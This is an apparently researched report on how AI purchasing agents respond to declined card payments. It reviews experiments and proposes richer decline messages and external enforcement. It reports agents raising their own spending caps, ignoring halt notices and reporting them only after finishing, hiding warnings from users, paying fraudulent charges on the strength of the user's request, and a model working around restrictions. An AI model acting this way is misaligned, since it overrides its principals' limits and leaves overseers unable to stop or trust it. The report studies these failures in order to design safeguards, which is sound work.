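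If a shop's filter lets card testing through, criminals learn which cards work, and the cardholders and their banks may bear the cost a year later. A stricter filter, such as one that blocks every customer after three refusals, will stop more attacks but also turn away more honest agents. To avoid both mistakes, the shop needs better information about who is making the payments.

Visa says it considers this trade-off before it blocks an attack. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (spring 2025) describes a review of the likely impact, meant to minimize the effect on legitimate activity. But that review covers only blocks by Visa, and a shop's own filter may reject an agent within a second without any such check.

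### What the schemes for identifying agents offer

Both networks acknowledge that merchants have trouble telling agents from malicious bots. In *From bot to buyer*, Visa's chief product officer, Forestell (2025), admits that agents' payments often trigger the patterns that older fraud systems are set up to block. He also reports that Visa saw transactions started by malicious bots rise 25% over six months, and 40% in the United States. He proposes Visa's own Trusted Agent Protocol as the solution.

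Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a merchant recognises an approved agent. The agent attaches a digital signature to its request. The merchant's system uses details in the request to reconstruct the text the agent signed, then checks the signature with the agent's public key. If the signature is valid, the request came from that agent and nobody altered it on the way. The protocol can also identify the consumer behind the agent, which helps when one AI company pays with thousands of people's cards.

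Mastercard registers and verifies agents before letting them pay on its network, its chief digital officer writes in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025). Each agent pays with tokens that make its transactions traceable. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains that Visa's and Mastercard's schemes both use Web Bot Auth to verify an agent's web traffic. Lohe and Allen work for Cloudflare, which helps websites filter automated visitors and is a partner in both schemes.

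A valid signature shows which agent sent a request, but not whether the agent is behaving sensibly. An approved agent could try twenty amounts in a minute and sign every request correctly. Stripe warns that criminals can use agents to test stolen card details, so a shop also can't assume that everyone who uses a well-known agent is honest. Neither Forestell nor Fourez discusses what an approved agent should do after a decline or how many attempts it may make. Visa's fact sheet on its monitoring programme contains no exemption for approved agents.

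When agents identify themselves, the shop still has better options than blocking all automated customers. It can count declines for each agent and each consumer, suspend an agent that is causing trouble, and complain to the company that runs it. The shop can do none of this with an agent that runs in an employee's browser without a registered identity, and such an agent remains hard to tell from a bot.

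Mastercard's scheme also includes data that could make some probing unnecessary. An agent can send the merchant a record of what the consumer wants, including the basket's contents, any transaction limit and how long the permission lasts. If that record gave a limit of $200, the furniture shop could reject the $240 order before contacting the issuer, and tell the agent why. This would work only if the company had put the card's cap in the record. If the record gave a limit of $300 but the card's cap was $200, the shop would submit the payment and the issuer would decline it as before.

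## What experiments show about agents that are refused

No published experiment appears to have given a purchasing agent a declined card and recorded what it did next, so we don't know how often an agent at the furniture shop would retry, switch to the employee's personal card, or stop and ask. The closest experiment, reported in *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), used a digital wallet instead of a card. Nine of ten models (the AI systems that agents run on) raised their own spending cap in at least one of 20 runs when it blocked a payment. The tenth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, always paid up to the limit and reported what was left unpaid.

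Other tests of paying agents often measure something other than their response to card declines, such as fraud detection in *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026). The rest of the evidence comes from agents that were refused in other ways, such as by a notice on a server or a blocked tool, and from agents that had money to spend but no card.

### Notices at the door

A server can't distinguish an agent from its owner when the agent logs in with the owner's credentials. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether a written notice could make such agents leave voluntarily. The "deny" notice appears at login and states that the server doesn't allow automated access and that AI agents should disconnect and report back. The notice doesn't block the login, so an agent can ignore it and continue.

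In the first experiment, agents had to check how much disk space a server was using. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini completed this harmless task in all ten runs without the notice and withdrew in all ten runs with it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saw the notice in two runs and withdrew in both.

Munirathinam then told the agents in their instructions that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four runs out of five, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew every time. Claude Code gave the server's notice more weight than a second-hand claim of permission. Munirathinam considers GPT-4o's response arguably correct, since an owner can make exceptions to a rule. The agent buying the chair faces a similar conflict between the employee's request and the decline of the company card, but the employee may have no authority to waive the cap.

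A larger experiment ran the disk-space task 20 times on each of five models. Among the four models that reliably received the notice, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew least often, in 55% of runs, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in 100%. The fifth, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, registered the notice in only three runs and didn't withdraw in any of them. In most of the other runs it produced unusable output and never connected, so its result is weak evidence about obedience.

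None of the agents withdrew in the 176 runs where they saw a milder notice, which either told them to slow down or gave a warning, so they weren't simply reacting to anything that looked official. But in 100 runs with the warning, no agent told the person it was working for about it. A purchasing agent with the same habit might buy the chair on its second attempt and never mention that the first card had failed.

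### Notices in the middle of a task

The second kind of notice, "halt", tells an agent that is already working to stop at once. The agent's task was to check a server's health by looking up its disk use, memory, load and busiest programs, and to write a summary. After the agent's first or second command, the halt notice appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

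GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work.

Munirathinam repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, placing the notice in the command output, and the model stopped in 16 of 20 runs. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none of 20. Without a notice, Gemini completed the whole health check in all ten runs, so a general tendency to finish early doesn't explain why it stopped.

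| Model | Withdrew after "deny" in the larger experiment | Stopped after "halt" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested on the server |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 of the 3 runs in which it registered the notice | Not tested on the server |

GPT-4o-mini always left when it saw the notice at login but never stopped once it had started work. Gemini was the least likely of the four main models to leave at login, but it usually stopped when interrupted. Testing an agent with a card that fails on the first purchase of the day may therefore reveal little about how it responds when a card fails on the ninth item out of ten.

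### Noticing a stop without obeying it

The two OpenAI models mentioned the halt notice in none of 20 runs when it came at the end of a command's output. They mentioned it in all 20 when it came as a message in the conversation, but they still didn't stop.

Munirathinam attributes this to agents searching a command's output for the figures they need and skipping the rest, whereas they read a message in the conversation as an instruction. Even when the request to stop came as a message, the agents typically ran the remaining commands, wrote the summary and only then mentioned that someone had asked them to stop, sometimes with an apology.

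Munirathinam acknowledges a milder interpretation, that an agent with two harmless commands left may be wrapping up rather than defying anyone. The experiment counts both as a failure to stop. The distinction hardly matters for a health check, but an agent that wraps up a purchase before reporting the refusal has already spent the money. For example, it might pay for the chair with the employee's card and only then report, honestly, that the company card was declined.

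The same gap appears in an experiment with payments. *ScamWorld* (2026) put web agents on fraudulent sites and recorded whether they voiced a concern and what they did next. After voicing a concern, they still went ahead in 328 of the 1,433 cases that involved a payment (23%), but in only 3 of the 360 that involved passwords, card details or access to a wallet.

When agents voiced a concern and still fell for the fraud, they usually cited the user's request as their reason (317 of 354 cases). Some treated a spending limit as approval for fees the user had never heard of. Such an agent would take "spend up to $200 on a chair" as permission to pay any charge that keeps the total below $200.

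Agents that avoided the fraud often concluded instead that the same request didn't cover the website's terms. On 105 tasks, agents running on different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions. So even when agents spot the problem, their decisions can differ because they disagree about what their principal has permitted.

### Stops imposed by software

Munirathinam also tested taking the decision to stop away from the agent. The software that ran the agent checked every result for a halt notice and ended the run as soon as it found one. This stopped six models in all 120 runs. When the same models had to stop by themselves on the same task, they did so in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100.

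The perfect score shows that the software recognised the notice every time. In 60 runs without a notice, the software never stopped an agent by mistake. The score isn't evidence of how agents behave, because an agent that gets no further turn can't continue. The task was also a mock-up, and the software could only stop agents that it was running itself.

All these experiments are small, and a handful of runs can establish little. GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs of the first deny experiment but in only 15 of 20 in the larger one. GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 20 runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its stopping rate extends to 17%. The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the most recent model in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, was tested only in the mock-up.

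### When a tool refuses

Unlike a notice, which leaves the agent free to continue, a decline blocks the payment. A tool's rejection of an agent's request is closer to a decline in this respect, and several recent studies have recorded what agents do next.

Many agents retry an action after it is refused. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested software that blocks an agent's forbidden actions. When the software gave no reason, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked attempts at 141 forbidden actions, or about 1.9 per action, compared with about 1.4 when the software gave a reason. Across five models, giving reasons cut blocked attempts from 983 to 719.

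The explanations did less to help agents finish their work. The share of tasks completed rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents also repeat refused payments. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports 9,385 blocked transfer requests in 4,960 runs, although the instructions had told the models to make them.

Agents don't always repeat a refused action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) placed similar software around agents doing simulated customer service. The software blocked 93 actions in 68 airline runs and 153 actions in 131 retail runs, on average fewer than two per affected run. The agents still completed the task in 52 of the 68 airline runs and 108 of the 131 retail runs.

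Many of those refusals were easy to fix. In the largest group, the agent hadn't looked something up or hadn't asked the customer to confirm, and it could go back and do so. An agent can't remove a $200 cap by completing a missed step. It can ask the finance team for an exception, but that may take a day and may not succeed.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a single scripted run involving a refusal for lack of funds. A simulated user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to transfer $1,000 from an account that held $180. The agent didn't execute the transfer. After the user corrected the amount to $50, the agent checked the new amount and transferred it. This is how an agent should respond to code 51 (insufficient funds), but one run can't show how often agents do so, and the user made it easy by correcting the amount at once.

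In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed a booking, the first attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without telling anyone. The software blocked the second attempt because the customer's confirmation covered only the first. The agent then handed the conversation to a person and named the rule that had stopped it. *NOMOS* requires fresh approval for every repeat because an unannounced retry can differ from what the customer agreed to. For card payments, this rule is sensible if the agent has changed anything, but it seems too strict if the seller, goods and amount are unchanged and an idempotency key prevents a double charge.

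A model's response to one refusing tool may not predict its response to another. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that the searchable material couldn't answer. Three models gave "don't know" answers 24.4% of the time on average when the search tool returned irrelevant passages, and 83.7% when it refused. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt had more effect on those two, raising the rate to 17.3%.

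Opus 5.5 is the model that never raised its own spending cap in the wallet experiment. The wallet and search results don't contradict each other, because an agent is still allowed to answer when its search finds nothing. It may answer wrongly, but it doesn't exceed its authority by answering.

### Agents that can say no to a seller

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, the most extensive recent test with money, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 current models a digital wallet and had each complete 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers. The client set a budget for each task and required an expense report. The payments were real but tiny, often a tenth of a cent, and used a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

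In 27 of the tasks, the main challenge was to get the necessary data within budget. The models passed 304 of 324 runs of these tasks, or 94%. To pass, an agent also needed a correct answer and an accurate expense report, so the 20 failures didn't necessarily involve overspending.

The models did much worse against dishonest sellers. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

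In one task, Opus and Sonnet each had $0.024 to spend and had already made twelve purchases totaling $0.012 when a seller asked them to pay again for the same data sheet. Opus refused and bought the sheet from a different seller for $0.010. Sonnet paid the first seller another $0.001. Sonnet's run cost less, $0.013 against $0.022, but it failed because the agent had paid twice for one item. Both stayed within the budget, so a cap on total spending would not have stopped either.

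Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 budget tasks but only 7 of the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers. It could follow a budget in its instructions but often failed to challenge a seller. The budget results give some support to telling an agent the cap on its card, although the benchmark didn't compare agents that knew their budget with agents that didn't.

The benchmark tests whether an agent keeps to a budget and refuses a seller, but not whether it accepts being refused. The instructions gave the budget from the start, whereas an agent with a company card may first discover the cap when a payment fails. The agents also had no access to an employee's personal card.

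The repeat charges are relevant to card payments whose confirmation gets lost, because an agent that pays whenever a seller asks, without checking its own records, is likely to pay twice in that case too.

Chen and colleagues ran each model only once on each task, and all the simulated sellers shared one wallet. Even if the nine encounters were independent, a model that refused in all nine could still be one that pays about a third of the time. All three researchers also work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway used to run all the models. They recommend that clients check receipts and prices before each payment and grant spending authority according to a model's measured performance. That advice is sound, but it also suits BlockRun, which sells access to models and publishes the measurements.

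### How far this applies to a declined card

The pressure to finish a task probably also affects agents whose card is declined. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept working after a halt notice, and the agents in *ScamWorld* cited the user's request as a reason to pay. An agent whose card has failed still hasn't bought what the user asked for, so it has at least as much reason to continue.

In the health check, however, agents only had to continue what they were already doing, whereas a decline blocks the agent's current approach. Submitting the same payment again takes little initiative, and the results from blocked tools suggest that agents will often do it. Using the employee's personal card takes more initiative, so the halt experiments are weak evidence that an agent would do that.

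Cases where a model persisted against an actual barrier are better evidence about workarounds. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that often kept trying where earlier models had stopped, and sometimes worked around the restrictions. The account gives no rate that applies to purchases, but it is a reason not to assume that a model will respect limits better just because it is newer.

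The most consistent result is that models behave differently from one another, and this almost certainly applies to card payments too. These differences appear at login, in the middle of a task, with dishonest sellers and with spending caps. A model's rank also changes from one setting to another, so a company can't assume that a model with a good record on repeat charges will also respect a decline. It would have to test declines separately, and test again when it changes the model.

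An agent is less likely to overlook a decline than a halt notice. The notice came after a successful command, next to the figures the agent wanted. At a checkout, the decline message replaces the order confirmation, and the agent can't complete the purchase without dealing with it. Agents mentioned the halt notice in none of 20 runs, a result that probably doesn't carry over to declines, but the finding that noticing isn't enough may well carry over.

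#### Money

The experiments give little reason to expect agents to be more careful with money than with a server's disk space. In *ScamWorld*, agents that had voiced a concern went ahead far more often when the next step was a payment than when it involved passwords or card details. The settings differ, though, and an agent that pays a repeat charge of $0.001 might hesitate over $240. The agents' greater caution with card details is mildly encouraging, because an agent that switches cards at a web checkout may have to enter new details. If the browser has already stored the employee's card, the agent may not have to enter any, and that caution may not apply.

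#### Whose refusal it is

In the deny experiment, the notice came from the server and named the visitors it excluded. With a company card, the agent's own principal sets the limit, which should give the agent a stronger reason to obey. But a generic decline doesn't show who set the limit, so an agent that would respect a clear order from the company may treat the decline as a problem on the shop's side.

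#### Familiar errors

The withdrawal rates of 55% to 100% are more likely to overstate than to understate how often an agent would stop after a generic decline. Notices that ban AI agents are unusual, and an agent has few examples of people ignoring them. Failed card payments are common, and people usually respond by checking the number and trying again or by using another card. Models learn largely from text written by people, so they have probably picked up that habit, and many checkout pages recommend it.

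#### A direct test

The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. A researcher could simulate the issuer's decline at a practice shop, as OpenAI's merchants do before they go live. Each agent would be told to buy a $240 chair with a card capped at $200. The researcher could vary the wording of the decline, whether the browser holds a second card, and whether anyone answers the agent's questions. The researcher would mainly record what the agent does first after the decline and whether its final report mentions the decline.

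Such a test would need many more runs than most of the studies above. If an agent never switched to the employee's card in 20 runs, its true rate of doing so could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 runs with no switches. At a rate of 1%, a company whose agents had 1,000 such declines a month could expect about ten payments a month on a card that nobody had offered.

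## What a decline should tell an agent

A good decline message helps an agent that would stop if it understood the refusal, but no message can make an unwilling agent stop. The models in the experiments differed widely in how they responded to declines. At the furniture shop, the agent reads "Your card was declined" and has to guess why, what the refusal covers and whom to ask.

### Six fields

A decline message would need six fields to spare the agent that guesswork:

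| Field | What it contains | Mistake the agent may make without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | The reason: a fault, wrong details, lack of funds, a limit, a prohibition or suspected fraud | It takes the company's cap for an outage and keeps trying |
| Scope | Whether the refusal covers the card, the amount, the seller or the whole purchase | It gives up on a permitted $180 chair, or buys the $240 one by another route |
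| Finality | Whether the same payment could succeed later, and when | It waits for a limit that never resets |
| Allowed next steps | What the principal permits the agent to do now | It follows the shop's advice to use another card |
| Who can lift it | The person or team that can change the rule | It gets approval from the employee, who has no power to give it |
| Reference number | An identifier for this one refusal | Finance can't find the refusal, or approves the wrong payment |

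A decline should specify which payments it rules out, as well as the reason. Under a per-payment limit, the agent can still buy a $180 chair, but if the monthly limit is used up, it can't buy even a cushion.

A final decline should include the date it stops applying, if there is one. "Until 1 November" lets the agent tell the employee how long the wait would be. If there is no date, wording such as "until someone changes the limit" shows that waiting won't help.

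The principal has to specify which next steps are allowed, because the agent can't infer them from the reason for the refusal. Two companies may set the same $200 cap. If a chair exceeds it, one company is happy for its agent to pick a cheaper one, while the other wants the agent to ask before it buys anything else.

A reference number matters most when several agents work for one company. Suppose two of them try to buy a $240 chair on the same afternoon, and finance replies that "the chair" is fine. Both agents could take that as permission, unless the reply quotes a reference number that limits it to one payment.

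Nobody in the payment chain knows all six things. The card's issuer knows the reason for a refusal, its scope and usually whether it is final, and it can assign a reference number. Only the company knows which next steps it permits and who can make an exception. The shop knows almost none of this. The company would have to write down the permitted next steps and the contact for exceptions when it sets up the card, and the issuer would add them to each refusal. This should not be technically difficult, since companies can already attach notes to an agent's card.

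### Designs that already exist

#### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport is a specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they happen. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the passport as a signed record of what an agent may do and its limits, such as a maximum per payment and a daily cap. When the agent asks to pay, the software compares the request with the passport and a list of rules, each of which pairs a condition with a reason code.

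If the company had set a $200 maximum, the request for $240 would produce the code oap.limit_exceeded. Other codes include oap.merchant_forbidden and oap.unknown_capability, which covers actions outside the passport. Each denial also includes a human-readable explanation, so the agent can tell the employee what went wrong.

The codes also distinguish denials caused by a rule from denials caused by a fault. If the software can't find the rules for an action, it denies the action with the code oap.fail_closed. The agent can then report a broken setup instead of telling the employee that the chair is too expensive.

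The design has no field for whether a refusal is final or who can lift it, and it checks for approval too late to help with the chair. The software denies a request at the first rule it breaks. If the request passes every rule and the passport requires approval, the software answers "escalate" instead of "allow". A $240 payment is therefore denied, even if finance would have wanted the chance to approve it. Uchibeke's approval setting is also a single yes or no for the whole passport, so turning it on would send a $20 cushion to finance as well. The reference software doesn't yet implement escalation.

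#### The Recuse notice

The notices in Munirathinam's experiments follow a published format called the Recuse Signal. Each notice has one line for software and a few sentences for people. The line starts with a fixed marker and a version number, followed by an instruction such as "deny" or "halt". Munirathinam says it can then give a reason, a scope, a link to further information, a policy, an identifier for later audits, a contact and an expiry. The format covers more of the six fields than any of the payment formats below.

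The format also requires an agent to treat a notice as "deny" if the instruction is unknown or the line is garbled. If only one of the details is unfamiliar, the agent ignores that detail and follows the rest. This is safe when the detail would have narrowed the refusal, because the agent then stops more than it had to. It is less safe when the detail would have widened the refusal, for example by extending it to all the company's cards.

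A purchasing agent could adopt the rule in a modified form. After a decline it doesn't understand, it shouldn't change the card, split the payment or look for another way to complete the purchase. It could still resend a request that received no response, using the same idempotency key.

The "halt" instruction suits a declined card well. The agent must stop, even if the task is unfinished. It may take one last step if that leaves things in a safe state, and it should then report the reason, the identifier and what it has done so far. One of the standard reasons is "budget-exceeded". For the chair, a safe last step might be to save the basket so that nobody has to find the chair again.

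#### Retry advice from processors

Payment processors already return advice that software can read, but they write it for merchants. PayPal sends Mastercard's advice code in one field and its meaning in another, so a developer doesn't have to look the code up. Paypercut, another processor, has separate fields for the network's decline code, the network's advice, its own advice and a next action, plus a trace number that the merchant can quote to support staff.

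The advice can be harmful when an agent reads it. Payabli's *Pay In unified response codes reference* recommends "Use a different card or payment method" both for a generic decline and for a payment declined because of a network's policy restriction. Like similar advice on checkout pages, this suits a merchant that wants to complete a sale, but an agent could mistake it for permission to do so. A next-steps field is therefore useful only if the agent knows who filled it in.

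### How the shopping protocols report a decline

Three open protocols cover purchases in which an agent's software exchanges structured messages with a shop or a payment provider. All three can report that a payment failed, but only some can make the agent bring in a person.

#### Agentic Commerce Protocol

According to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, Stripe created the standard of that name with OpenAI and Meta. The protocol's *Checkout* reference page lists six error codes, and only "payment_declined" covers a refused payment. The error also includes a message and can identify the part of the order that caused the problem. It has no field for the scope of the decline, whether it is final, what to do next or whom to ask.

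Two other codes mean that the buyer has to act. "requires_sign_in" means that the buyer has to log in, and "requires_3ds" means that the payment needs 3-D Secure, an extra check in which the cardholder confirms it with the issuer. Neither code fits a company's spending cap, because an employee can confirm their identity and still not be allowed to spend $240.

After a failed payment, the order may return to the state "ready_for_payment", according to Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout lifecycle*. It was in the same state before the agent first tried to pay, so an agent that checks only the state sees no sign that it should stop.

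Payment companies also implement the protocol differently. The reference page gives a failed payment the web status 402, "Payment Required". Adyen's version returns a declined payment with status 200, which normally means success, and puts the details in the messages. Software that checks only the status could report that it has bought the chair. Some of these details may have changed, because the reference page's version is dated 11 December 2025 and xpay's *ACP*, a vendor's guide, lists a stable revision from 17 April 2026.

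PayPal's own interface for shopping agents takes a similar approach. PayPal counts declined payments among the problems that agents can "potentially resolve" and also returns status 200 for them. Its responses can include suggested actions, each marked as suitable for automatic use or not. In PayPal's example, the agent may automatically show similar colours when a product is unavailable. A suggestion to try another card should never be marked as suitable for automatic use, because the payment would come from a different account.

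#### Universal Commerce Protocol

Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, each error has a severity, and two of the four severities require a handover to the buyer. "requires_buyer_input" means that the shop needs information it can't collect through the interface. "requires_buyer_review" means that the order is complete but a rule requires the buyer's approval. The protocol's example is an order over $500 that needs additional verification. In both cases, the shop must supply a link, and the agent's platform must use it to bring the buyer in.

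A failed payment normally doesn't trigger a handover to the buyer. The specification recommends marking the standard error "payment_failed" as "recoverable", so that platforms can offer a change of payment method. Under the specification, platforms also fix recoverable errors before handing over to the buyer, so if an order has both a failed payment and a rule that requires review, the platform deals with the payment first.

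None of the four severities means that the agent should stop trying. Even "unrecoverable" only means that there is no order to act on, and the platform may start again with a new one. The specification recommends marking a decline as "recoverable" but doesn't require it, so a shop could use "requires_buyer_review" instead. That would bring the employee to the checkout, though not the finance team, and it would interrupt other buyers who had only mistyped a security code.

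Shops also have to check how each name is defined. The core specification defines "payment_failed" simply as failed payment processing, but Google's list reserves it for technical problems.

#### AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that an "open" mandate contains conditions, such as a price range, a total budget or a list of permitted sellers. When the agent has found something to buy, it adds a "closed" mandate for that one purchase. The sample payment mandate has a maximum of $200.

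With that mandate, the purchase of the $240 chair would go as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket and signs a closed mandate for $240.
2. It sends both mandates to the credential provider, the service that supplies the card details, such as a wallet.
3. The credential provider compares $240 with the $200 maximum and refuses to release the card details.
4. It returns a signed payment receipt with the status "Error".

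The shop never receives any card details, so it can't submit a payment for the issuer to decline. The failed attempt therefore can't add to the card networks' retry counts or fees.

The receipt has fields for an error code, a description, the payment's identifier and a reference to the exact mandate. If an open mandate doesn't settle whether the purchase is allowed, the shop or credential provider can return the error "unresolved_constraint" and bring the user back to approve it. AP2 can therefore reach the principal without relying on the agent's judgement, provided that the user who signed the mandate can also make exceptions.

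An issuer can decline a purchase that the credential provider has approved, for example when the mandate allows $300, the card allows only $200 and the price falls between them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the payment processor to return a signed receipt for this decline too, but the processor can't give a reason that the issuer has withheld.

The agent may not present another open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the last one. This prevents it from buying two chairs at once. It also makes a rejection the signal that the agent may try again, but the receipt has no field to show whether it should.

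| Field | Open Agent Passport | Recuse notice | Agentic Commerce Protocol | Universal Commerce Protocol | AP2 receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Reason code | Reason | Error code | Error code | Error code |
| Scope | Only in the explanation | Scope | Part of the order at fault | Part of the order at fault | One payment |
| Finality | None | Expiry | None | None for a refused payment | None |
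| Next steps | Escalation, not yet implemented | Stop and report | None | Severity | Return to the user, for one error |
| Who can lift it | None | Contact | None | The buyer, for two severities | The user, for one error |
| Reference | Signed audit record | Identifier | Request identifier | Checkout identifier | Payment identifier |

### The dispute over giving reasons

An agent that knows why a payment failed can explain the reason to the employee, ask the right person for an exception or choose an alternative that the company permits. Without a reason, it can do little except report the failure or guess. In the *LEANGUARD* experiments, agents that received reasons made about a quarter fewer blocked attempts, which gives this some support.

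The objection to giving an agent the reason for a decline is that the reason also reveals where the limit is. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes a system based on this objection. A language model plans a task, and separate software checks every action in the plan. If the software blocks an action, it reports only that the action failed, so the model can't distinguish a forbidden action from a broken tool.

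Guerin and Guerin argue that a model which sees why a rule blocked it can adjust its next request to fit the rule, and that an attacker who has taken control of the model can do the same on purpose. A model that never sees the software's decisions has nothing to adapt to. They report that Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences that operate within a model's own processing, and that attackers who adapted to those defences defeated every one, with success rates above 90%.

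This evidence doesn't transfer well to a spending cap. The 12 defences relied on training, prompts and filters, which an attacker might manipulate or evade. A cap is a comparison between two numbers, so someone who knows it is $200 still can't make the issuer approve $240. Knowing the cap helps only with payments that fit under it, and as the limit-probing calculation showed, a few bare refusals are enough to find a round figure anyway.

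The argument is much stronger for fraud checks, which depend on patterns that a thief would like to know. Shopify's *new rejection reason codes in payments apps graphql api* lists a code for payments blocked as suspected card testing. An honest agent that saw this code would learn that its repeated attempts look like fraud and that it should stop, but a criminal would learn that the shop had detected the card testing.

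Hiding the reason also has a drawback, which *KAIJU* itself illustrates. When an action fails, the system automatically tries other parameters or another tool. It can't ask the user, so it must find a solution or state in its final answer that it couldn't. In one test with a missing software library, a conventional agent stopped after 12 seconds to ask how to proceed, while *KAIJU* found another way and finished in 31.7 seconds. That persistence is welcome when a library is missing, but it leads to workarounds when a company has refused a payment. If the reason is hidden, the system can't tell the two cases apart and will persist in both.

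Guerin and Guerin can reply that their software checks every substitute too. If the employee's personal card is outside the agent's permissions, the software never shows it to the model. This is a good answer for anything the company thought to forbid, but it doesn't help with a purchase that passes every check but that finance would have stopped if anyone had asked. Their 40-query comparison measured speed and completion, so it doesn't show how much safety the secrecy adds.

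### Different messages for different recipients

The dispute becomes easier to settle if the shop, the agent and the company don't all have to receive the same message. In *KAIJU*, the outside service that rules on an action already gives its reason to the checking software, which keeps it from the model. A card platform could likewise send a generic code to the shop and the full reason to the people and software entitled to it:

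| Recipient | Channel | If the payment exceeds the cap | If the issuer suspects fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture shop | Card network | Generic decline, with advice on whether to retry | The same |
| Agent | Its own authenticated connection to the card platform | All six fields | An instruction to stop and contact the principal |
| Finance team | Dashboard and notification | All six fields | The reason, and a way to confirm or reject the payment |

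The shop loses little by not learning why a card was declined, because it can still learn whether to retry. Mastercard's advice codes already separate retry advice from the reason for the decline. A thief who types a stolen card number into the shop's website sees only the generic message. The honest agent learns the reason if a limit or a prohibition caused the decline, since secrecy protects little there, but not if a fraud check did, since secrecy protects more.

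Under this arrangement, somebody at the company has to connect each agent to each card platform, list who can approve what, and update the list when people leave. Each connection also adds a credential to protect, since anyone who steals it can read the card's limits. The connection should therefore let the agent read refusals but not change controls.

The agent also has to match the shop's decline to the card platform's explanation. The decline may arrive first, and the shop's page won't show the platform's reference number. The agent can match the two by card, amount, seller and time, which works for a single $240 payment but not when two agents use the same card for the same purchase. If no explanation arrives within, say, ten seconds, the agent should treat the reason for the decline as unknown.

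#### Where it fails

Authentication proves which agent is asking, but hidden text on a web page may have taken over that agent. AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this and treats all agents as potential attackers. The full message should therefore leave out anything that would do serious harm if disclosed. It can include a $200 cap, but not the details of a fraud filter.

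If the shop's own filter blocked the payment, the card platform may have no record of it. An agent that finds no record can report that the shop or its processor probably stopped the payment. It should say "probably" because the record could also be missing at first if the notification is slow.

An ordinary web checkout is where agents most often fail to learn why a payment was declined, because many companies won't have given the agent any other connection. Crossmint, which supplies checkout software, shows developers a banner that reads "Your payment was declined. Try a different payment method." when no specific reason is available. If the payment was on the employee's personal card, the company's card platform can't help.

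The company can make up for much of this by putting the fields in the agent's instructions in advance. An agent whose instructions include the $200 cap, the permitted alternatives and the person to ask can work out most of the message when a $240 payment fails. It lacks only the reference number and certainty that the cap was the reason, since the card could have expired the same day.

### Two messages about the same chair

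Here is a full decline message for the chair beside the bare one:

| Field | Full message | Bare message |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Spending control: $240.00 is above this card's limit of $200.00 per payment | "Card declined" |
| Scope | Any payment above $200.00 with this card. The shop and the type of goods are permitted | |
| Finality | Applies until the company changes the limit. Waiting will not help | |
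| Allowed next steps | Offer the employee a chair for $200.00 or less, request an exception, or stop. Do not use another card or divide the payment | |
| Who can lift it | The finance team. The employee cannot | |
| Reference | R-2407 | |

With the bare message, a cooperative agent can check that it typed the card number correctly, but it can't tell whether the card has expired, the issuer is down or the company objects to the price. It should tell the employee that the company card was declined for a $240 chair and that it doesn't know why. The employee doesn't know either, so they ask finance. Someone there looks up the $240 decline in the card's records, finds the spending control and explains it to the employee, who then tells the agent what to do.

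With the full message, the agent can immediately tell the employee that the chair is $40 over the company's limit and ask whether to buy a $180 model instead or ask finance for an exception. If the employee accepts the cheaper chair, the agent buys it with the same card without involving finance.

If the employee needs the $240 chair, the agent writes to finance, quoting R-2407, the price, the shop and the employee's reason. Finance can approve that one payment and raise the cap until it goes through. The agent then submits a new payment with a new idempotency key. If delivery has since raised the total to $255, the approval no longer covers it, and the agent has to ask again. If finance says no, the refusal expands to cover this chair at this price by any route, and the agent should tell the employee so instead of looking for another shop.

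Getting an exception may take as many messages as the investigation did, but nobody has to find out what went wrong first. The full message also makes later misconduct easier to recognise. An agent that switches to the employee's card after reading "Card declined" may have misunderstood the situation. If it switches after reading a message that forbids using other cards, the company knows that unclear wording wasn't the cause.

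## Stopping the agent from outside, and what it should report

An agent can ignore a decline message, however clear it is. A company that wants to be certain the agent will stop has to leave that decision to software the agent doesn't control, like the software that ended every run in Munirathinam's halt study. A card's spending control already works this way, but only for that card.

Even if the company lowered its cap to $100 or froze its card, the agent could still buy the chair with the employee's personal card. To stop the agent from switching cards, the company needs a rule that applies before the agent chooses a card.

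### A check on every way to pay

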